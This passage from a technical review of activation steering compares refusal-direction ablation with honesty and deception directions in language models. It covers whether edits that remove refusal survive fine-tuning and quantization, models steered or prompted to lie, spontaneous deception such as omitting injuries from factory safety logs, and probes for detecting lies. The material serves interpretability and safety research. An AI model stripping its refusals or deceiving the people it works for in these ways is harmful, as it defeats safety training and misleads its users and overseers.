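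### Low-rank tuning and quantization

Glass and colleagues trained every parameter because they considered this the worst case for an edit. Most people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which takes fewer computing resources. It leaves each weight matrix fixed and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. Glass and colleagues expect the edit to persist under LoRA too, since a low-rank correction can disturb it in fewer ways.

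The edit is itself low-rank, which weakens that argument. Orthogonalization subtracts r̂(r̂ᵀW), the product of a single column and a single row, so even a rank-1 LoRA update to that matrix could reverse it exactly. However, the small reversal fractions under full fine-tuning suggest that training usually wouldn't find that update.

Evidence on a different kind of edit does favor LoRA. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) stored new facts in the weights of several models and found that full fine-tuning damaged markedly more of them than LoRA did. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that GPT-2 XL lost inserted facts more readily than facts learned in its original training. If behaviors work the same way, that would help explain why refusal, which the models had learned before the edit, came back after so few examples. However, both studies measured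 whether facts survived, and facts are different from suppressed behaviors.

Quantization, another common change, stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and rounding can cancel a change that is small compared with the gap between them. *QUAIL* (2026) measured this for unlearning, training meant to make a model forget something. The average weight had changed by 0.00003, while the gap at 4 bits was 0.268, so nearly every weight rounded to the same value as before unlearning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation for why 4-bit rounding can bring forgotten knowledge back.

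*CACHE-UK* (2026) extends the argument to rank-one edits, which include orthogonalization. It claims that rounding erases any such edit whose largest entry is smaller than the gap. This is probably too pessimistic for orthogonalization, because its many small changes add up along one direction.

Suppose r̂ has 4,096 equal entries of 1/64, and a column of W has a projection of 1 onto it. Orthogonalization changes each weight in the column by 1/64, or about 0.016. If the gap between allowed values is 0.4 and the weights are spread evenly within the gaps, only about 160 of the 4,096 weights (4%) round to a different value than in the unedited model. But each of those moves by the full 0.4, so together they change the projection by 160 × 0.4 / 64 = 1, and the whole edit survives. Rounding also adds random errors, which here would leave a projection of about 0.12 instead of zero.

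This is a rough calculation about the weights and doesn't predict behavior. Unlearning results also differ by method. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) edited a model at 16-bit precision and then quantized it to 4 bits, and the model's score on one unlearning benchmark fell only from 0.770 to 0.748.

Runtime edits seem to tolerate quantization fairly well. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) used steering to reduce toxicity in two models and found that it still worked at 8 and 4 bits. Recomputing the edit on the quantized model made no significant difference to toxicity in any of 24 comparisons.

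A test of whether quantization damages a stored refusal edit would need a quantized copy of the unedited model as a control. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding alone shifted refusal in opposite directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Without that control, a researcher who saw refusal rise in an edited model after quantization couldn't tell whether the rounding had damaged the edit or would have raised refusal in the unedited model too.

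## Honesty and deception directions compared with the refusal direction

Most of the evidence so far on how clean and durable these edits are comes from refusal. Results for honesty and deception directions are more mixed. A single direction may control refusal more cleanly than it controls honesty, but the studies used different methods. In the best-known refusal result, Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer of thirteen chat models. The deception studies below add a vector at a limited set of layers. When Arditi and colleagues instead subtracted the refusal vector at one layer, the damage was clearly larger, so the difference in method may partly explain why refusal edits look cleaner.

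A brief search found no study that ablates an honesty or deception direction at every layer and token, so the refusal experiment seems to have no direct counterpart for these behaviors. Without one, an apparent difference between refusal and deception has three possible explanations. The model may represent refusal more simply, perhaps along one direction, while deception uses several. Researchers may have extracted a better direction for refusal. The edits being compared may also differ in operation, coverage or strength.

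A poorly extracted direction can make a behavior look hard to control. Suppose a single direction t̂ carries a trait, and the extracted direction r̂ has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. An activation of 10t̂ then has a projection of 6 onto r̂. Ablation subtracts 6r̂, which removes only 3.6 of the 10 units along t̂ and moves the activation 4.8 units perpendicular to t̂. To shift the trait by 8 units, a researcher has to add 13.3 units along r̂, which also moves the activation 10.7 units perpendicular to t̂.

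In general, ablation leaves a share 1 − c² of the trait in place, and addition causes √(1 − c²)/c units of unrelated movement per unit of intended movement. A researcher using this direction would find ablation weak and addition damaging, even though a single direction controls the behavior completely.

### Steering a model that was told to lie

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) distinguish lies from hallucinations, which are false answers from a model that is trying to answer correctly. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 200 pairs of prompts, one asking for a truthful statement and the other for an untruthful one. At each layer, they took the main axis along which the paired activations differed.

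When told to lie, the unsteered model still answered honestly 20% of the time. Adding the honesty vectors at layers 10 to 15 raised this to 60%, and subtracting them lowered it to zero. The strength that gave 60% honesty slightly lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 61.3% to 59.7%. Steering toward lying at half that strength lowered it more, to 57.1%.

An honesty rate of 60% is well short of the near-complete suppression of refusal, but the honesty steering had to work against an explicit instruction to lie, which stayed in the prompt where later layers could attend to it again. Refusal on instruction is a closer comparison, and *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* found that even five directions didn't reliably control it in the same Llama model. The gap may therefore reflect a difference between instructed and trained behavior rather than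 between honesty and refusal.

Huan and colleagues also report an experiment that is easy to confuse with directional ablation, but it removes attention heads instead of a direction. They searched the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B for the ones whose removal reduced lying most, using questions that the model usually got right when asked plainly and almost always lied about when told to. Setting the outputs of 12 heads to zero reduced lying to about the rate of ordinary mistakes.

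Zeroing a head removes everything it writes, but other components can still write along the deception direction. Directional ablation removes only one direction, but from the output of every component. The head experiment suggests that a few components matter a great deal for instructed lying in this model, but we can't infer from it what ablating the deception direction would do.

### A direction that neither produced lies nor restored the truth

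In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) reports a much clearer failure in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The vector was the mean activation during false answers, prompted by a role-play instruction, minus the mean during honest ones. Nyoma added it at several layers and strengths while the model answered questions it normally got right.

The correct word disappeared from all eight answers, but the replacements weren't plausible lies. Mercury became "Harmony" and Everest became "Snowfall". When Nyoma required a specific, believable false answer, none of the eight answers qualified at any layer or strength. Moderate strengths made the model unsure of its answer instead. Subtracting the vector from a lying model didn't restore the truth in any of eight cases.

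Nyoma concludes that deception in these models is "linearly readable but not linearly writable". The evidence that it is readable includes an AUC of 0.93, which means that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

However, this AUC measures the performance of a classifier trained on one family of models and tested on another, not of the vector that Nyoma added. Because different families have different activation spaces, the classifier's input was 48 cosine similarities between each activation and the activations for a fixed set of neutral prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the same direction detects lies well and steers badly. The classifier also depended partly on the form of the prompts. After Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones, it still transferred between Qwen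 and SmolLM2 but no longer transferred for pairs that included Phi-3.

A probe's AUC should also be compared with the AUCs of random directions, which can be well above 0.5. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model recognizes a deceptive answer, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.96. The 95th percentile for random directions on the same activations was 0.75 to 0.87. If two groups of activations differ in many ways, almost any direction will separate them to some extent.

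The steering may have failed because of how the vector was built, more than because of anything about deception. The vector is the difference between activations on role-play prompts and on plain questions, so it contains the role-play as well as the lie. Adding it could push the model toward fiction, and "Harmony" and "Snowfall" look roughly like that. A second vector, from a bluffing game, did no better, which counts against this explanation.

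There were also only eight independent trials, and zero successes in eight are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 37% at the 95% confidence level. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may also be bad at making up believable lies, regardless of what is added to its activations.

The same paper includes one small test relevant to comparing addition with removal. Nyoma trained GPT-2 small to answer falsely whenever a trigger appeared. With the trigger present, the model answered an average of 7.7 out of 20 questions correctly. Adding an honesty vector raised this to 10.0, and so did an edit that Nyoma calls "projection" but does not define. If projection means ablation, the two operations worked equally well in this test, but the model is very old and its accuracy reached only 50%.

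### Instructed and spontaneous deception in a larger model

Addition worked far better in Llama-3.1-70B. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared prompts that told the model to deceive with prompts that only gave it a reason to. In one prompt of the second kind, the model compiles safety logs for a factory that would face heavy fines if the logs mentioned an injury. Luikham computed separate difference-in-means vectors for fabrication (stating something false) and omission (leaving out something relevant).

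Luikham normalized the vectors and added them at every token in each of layers 19 to 32, with strengths up to 1.5 in either direction. A language model scored the answers for deception and coherence, both from 0 to 100. The table gives the deception scores at a strength of 1, with coherence in parentheses, for vectors taken from the last token of the prompt. The last column gives the range of deception scores for six random directions.

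| Prompt and type of deception | Unsteered | Instructed vector | Spontaneous vector | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vector subtracted* | | | | |
| Incentive to deceive, fabrication | 6.2 (100) | 1.3 (100) | 3.6 (100) | 4.1–10.5 |
| Incentive to deceive, omission | 49.7 (100) | 17.4 (99) | 14.0 (100) | 44.7–59.9 |
| Told to deceive, fabrication | 91.0 (90) | 6.9 (94) | 37.8 (92) | 82.7–92.3 |
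| Told to deceive, omission | 79.9 (91) | 14.3 (93) | 40.2 (91) | 79.3–81.0 |
| *Vector added* | | | | |
| Incentive to deceive, fabrication | 6.2 (100) | 84.8 (97) | 45.9 (93) | 3.9–7.3 |
| Incentive to deceive, omission | 49.7 (100) | 75.5 (96) | 87.8 (98) | 37.1–51.7 |
| Told to be honest, fabrication | 0.4 (95) | 78.3 (89) | 22.4 (91) | 0.3–0.7 |
| Told to be honest, omission | 2.3 (96) | 82.1 (91) | 80.9 (82) | 3.6–5.3 |

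These effects are large, and almost all are far outside the random range. They also show that a vector can nearly eliminate fabrication even when the prompt demands it, so the 60% in the smaller Llama model isn't a general limit on steering honesty. The two experiments used different model sizes, methods of extracting the directions, numbers of edited layers and scoring methods, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

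The model rarely fabricated without an instruction, which left little to suppress in the first row. Luikham therefore looked separately at the scenarios where the unsteered model had fabricated. Subtracting the instructed vector made 97% of these answers honest, and subtracting the spontaneous one made 86% honest. Random directions made 35% honest on average. Any sufficiently strong disturbance seems to change many of these answers, so only the excess over 35% is evidence that the specific direction matters.

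The coherence scores also understate how much these edits disturb the model. Subtracting the vectors in the table raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.81 to between 7.28 and 8.54, an increase of 51% to 78%, although average coherence never fell below 91. Random directions matched for length and applied at the same strength raised perplexity by only 6% to 8%, so they do not control for this disturbance.

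The number of layers may help explain that gap. If each vector has length one and the vectors at neighboring layers are similar, adding them at 14 layers moves the stream by up to 14 units. If the control used a different random direction at every layer, its additions would be nearly perpendicular and would move the stream by only about √14, or 3.7, units. Using the same random direction at all 14 layers would avoid this mismatch.

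### Where the direction comes from

Luikham's results also show that the choice of direction matters even when the model, behavior, operation, layers and strength stay the same. The vectors in the table come from the last token of the prompt. Luikham also took vectors from the tokens of the answers, and some of these had the opposite of the intended effect. On prompts with only an incentive, subtracting the answer-token vector for spontaneous fabrication raised fabrication from 6.2 to 20.4. On prompts that told the model to deceive, subtracting the answer-token vector for spontaneous omission raised omission from 79.9 to 95.2 and cut coherence from 91 to 48. Perplexity was 64.5 with that vector and 8.5 with the corresponding prompt vector. The high omission score may be due to garbled text, which leaves out most facts.

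The answer tokens are the best place to detect spontaneous deception. Probes trained and tested on them separated deceptive answers from honest ones with about 93% balanced accuracy, while probes trained and tested on the last prompt token scored 53%, barely above chance. But a researcher who had tried only the answer tokens might have concluded that deception is hard to control with a single direction. One likely reason detection and control work best at different tokens is that activations in the middle of a lie reflect what the model has already written, while activations just before the answer may contain more of what determines how the answer will begin.

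A detector can also fail because of how a lie is worded. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) tested directions built by having models play honest and deceptive characters. In Llama-3.3-70B, one published direction of this kind had an AUC of 0.148 on a set of lies, so it usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive. In nearly all of these lies, the model falsely denied knowing something. When a false denial and an honest one had identical wording, none of the character-based directions at the middle layer did better than random directions.

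*The Geometry of Lies* then built a direction from what the model knew. The researchers wrote the same denial into every reply, so the wording was identical whether or not the model could answer the question. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two models, and narrowly in a third. An apparent single deception direction may thus be a direction for a style of answering, and its failure as a control would be weak evidence about how the model represents deception.

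Refusal is easier to label than lying. Researchers can usually recognize a refusal by reading the answer, but they can't call an answer a lie without establishing what the model knew. The labels used to find a refusal direction are therefore likely to be more accurate, which could make that direction better even if the model represented both behaviors equally simply.

### Overlap between directions

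Deception could also be harder to control because it involves several directions. Luikham compared the vectors for instructed and spontaneous deception at layer 35. On the answer tokens, their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Luikham concluded that the two kinds of deception share a component, because the cosine similarity of two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically has a magnitude of 0.011.

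That baseline is probably too low. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) measured the overlap between directions for lying and for sycophancy in six models and found cosines of 0.44 to 0.73. As a control, it shuffled the labels 500 times and recomputed the cosine each time. The 95th percentile of the shuffled cosines was between 0.30 and 0.50. In Llama-3.1-8B, the real overlap was 0.44 and the shuffled threshold was 0.38. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and difference vectors tend to align with those directions even when the labels are meaningless. A shared component between two kinds of deception is still plausible, but 0.52 is much weaker evidence for it than a comparison with 0.011 suggests.

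Luikham's vectors for instructed and spontaneous deception were almost perpendicular on the last prompt token, with cosines of 0.05 and 0.01, yet each vector reduced both kinds of deception. This is some of the better evidence that more than one direction can control deception. But Luikham measured those cosines at layer 35 and edited layers 19 to 32, where the vectors may have been more similar.

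The trait vectors can also overlap with the refusal direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, studied vectors for traits such as sycophancy, hallucination and openness in six chat models. None was meant to change refusal, but many did. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted how steering would shift the model's safety behavior. A trait's meaning predicted the shift less well, because some vectors for seemingly unrelated traits had substantial effects.

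Li and colleagues then removed the overlapping part from each steering vector before adding it. With r̂ as the refusal direction and v as the trait vector, this gives

v' = v − r̂(r̂ᵀv)

The correction applies the directional ablation formula to the steering vector instead of the activation. For example, if v is 10 units long and has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with r̂, its component along the refusal direction is 3 units long. Removing that component leaves a vector of length √(100 − 9), or about 9.5, so the trait vector changes very little. The correction consistently reduced the unintended effect on safety, which supports the idea that the overlap causes at least part of that effect.

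Comparing honesty with refusal is complicated because steering with an honesty vector that overlaps with the refusal direction will also make the model decline more or fewer requests. A researcher will count this as a side effect and may conclude that honesty is entangled with other behaviors. The overlap might come from the way the model represents honesty or from the examples used to compute the vector. For instance, if the honest examples contain more answers that decline to speculate than the dishonest ones do, the difference between the honest and dishonest means will include some refusal.

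### One method on many behaviors

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied the same edit to 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, which directly tests whether behaviors differ. For each behavior, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. A language model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed the behavior.

Steering toward personality traits scored 90.8 on average, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model. For a group of undesirable traits that included deception, steering scored 71.3 and prompting 69.4. Steering was much worse than prompting at imitating public figures, scoring 51.4 against 89.1. The operation and the layer were the same throughout, so they alone can't explain these differences.

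The ranking is not very stable, however. In the same paper's sweep over steering strengths, character types (such as pirates) and formatting habits reached the highest scores, while personality traits and the undesirable traits peaked lower. In the final comparison, character types scored only 67.1, well below personality traits. How steerable a behavior looks therefore seems to depend on the steering strength and the test questions. Steering also produced much less coherent responses than prompting, with an average coherence of 49.3 compared with about 88.

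Using the same method for every behavior also doesn't produce equally good directions. Bas and Novak tested whether behaviors with a larger gap between positive and negative examples were easier to steer and found no relationship (correlation −0.045). So there is no easy way to tell before steering whether one behavior got a worse vector than another. The study can show that behaviors respond differently to the same method, but not whether the cause is the model's representation or the extracted vector.

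### Several methods on several behaviors

SteeringSafety, the benchmark by Siu and colleagues, applies five methods to each of five targets in the same models. The targets are refusal, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias. Deception isn't among them. Hallucination is the closest, but a hallucinating model may not know that what it says is false.

Siu and colleagues measure side effects by the root mean square change in score across all the tests that do not belong to the target. If two other tests moved by 3 and 4 points, for instance, the result would be √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.5. They then divide the improvement on the target by this number, so a higher ratio means a cleaner edit, and a negative one means that the target behavior moved the wrong way. These are the ratios for the two larger models:

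| Method | Refusal, Llama | Refusal, Qwen | Hallucination, Llama | Hallucination, Qwen | Bias, Llama | Bias, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation at all layers | 6.50 | 4.48 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 5.46 | 6.76 |
| Affine editing at one layer | 7.72 | 9.40 | 0.32 | 1.16 | 4.08 | 2.09 |
| Addition, vector from multiple-choice answers | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 4.14 | −0.05 |
| Addition, main axis of variation | 0.53 | 0.19 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 2.12 | 5.18 |
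| Addition at several layers | −0.28 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 1.40 | 8.70 |

Whether refusal looks cleaner than hallucination depends on the method. Refusal has by far the higher ratio with the two methods that remove a direction, but hallucination usually does with the three additive methods. With the third model, Gemma-2-2B, included, refusal has the higher ratio in all five comparisons that use removal and in only two of the nine that use addition. Comparing refusal under ablation with hallucination under addition would therefore have been very misleading about the two behaviors.

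Refusal doesn't stand out even under ablation. In Llama-3.1-8B, its ratio of 6.50 is only slightly above the 5.46 for bias, and in Qwen2.5-7B bias has the higher ratio. The ratios are not fully comparable across targets, because the models already did well on the bias tests and had less room to improve. A ratio can also be high when the edit achieves little, if the side effects are even smaller.

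The benchmark tests each method on each target, so we can compare targets under the same method or methods on the same target. But the methods also differ in coverage and in where their directions come from, so we can't tell from the table whether addition itself works poorly for refusal.

The strength of the additions is another reason for caution. Siu and colleagues scaled every direction to length one and tried only whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. An addition of at most 3 units may be too weak to do much in Qwen2.5-7B, where Shih and colleagues steered with a vector about 70 times as long. Arditi and colleagues added the refusal vector at its natural length, which could partly explain why their additions changed refusal when those in this benchmark mostly didn't.

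The choice of target and method also affects which other behaviors change. Steering refusal made the models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong a conversation, while reasoning scores barely changed. Steering hallucination shifted political opinions to the left in Gemma-2-2B and to the right in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, two of the additive methods reduced unsupported claims about the world, but one also reduced contradictions of the text in the prompt, while the other increased them. The target and model were the same, so this difference in side effects must come from the methods.

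Ablation has no refusal score in Gemma-2-2B because ablating any of the candidate refusal directions exceeded the researchers' KL limit on ordinary instructions. Ablation for bias stayed within the limit and had a ratio of 5.22. Affine editing at one layer, which also uses a single direction, had a ratio of 5.96 for refusal. A single direction could therefore control refusal fairly cleanly in this model, although ablating one at every layer changed the model's other predictions too much.
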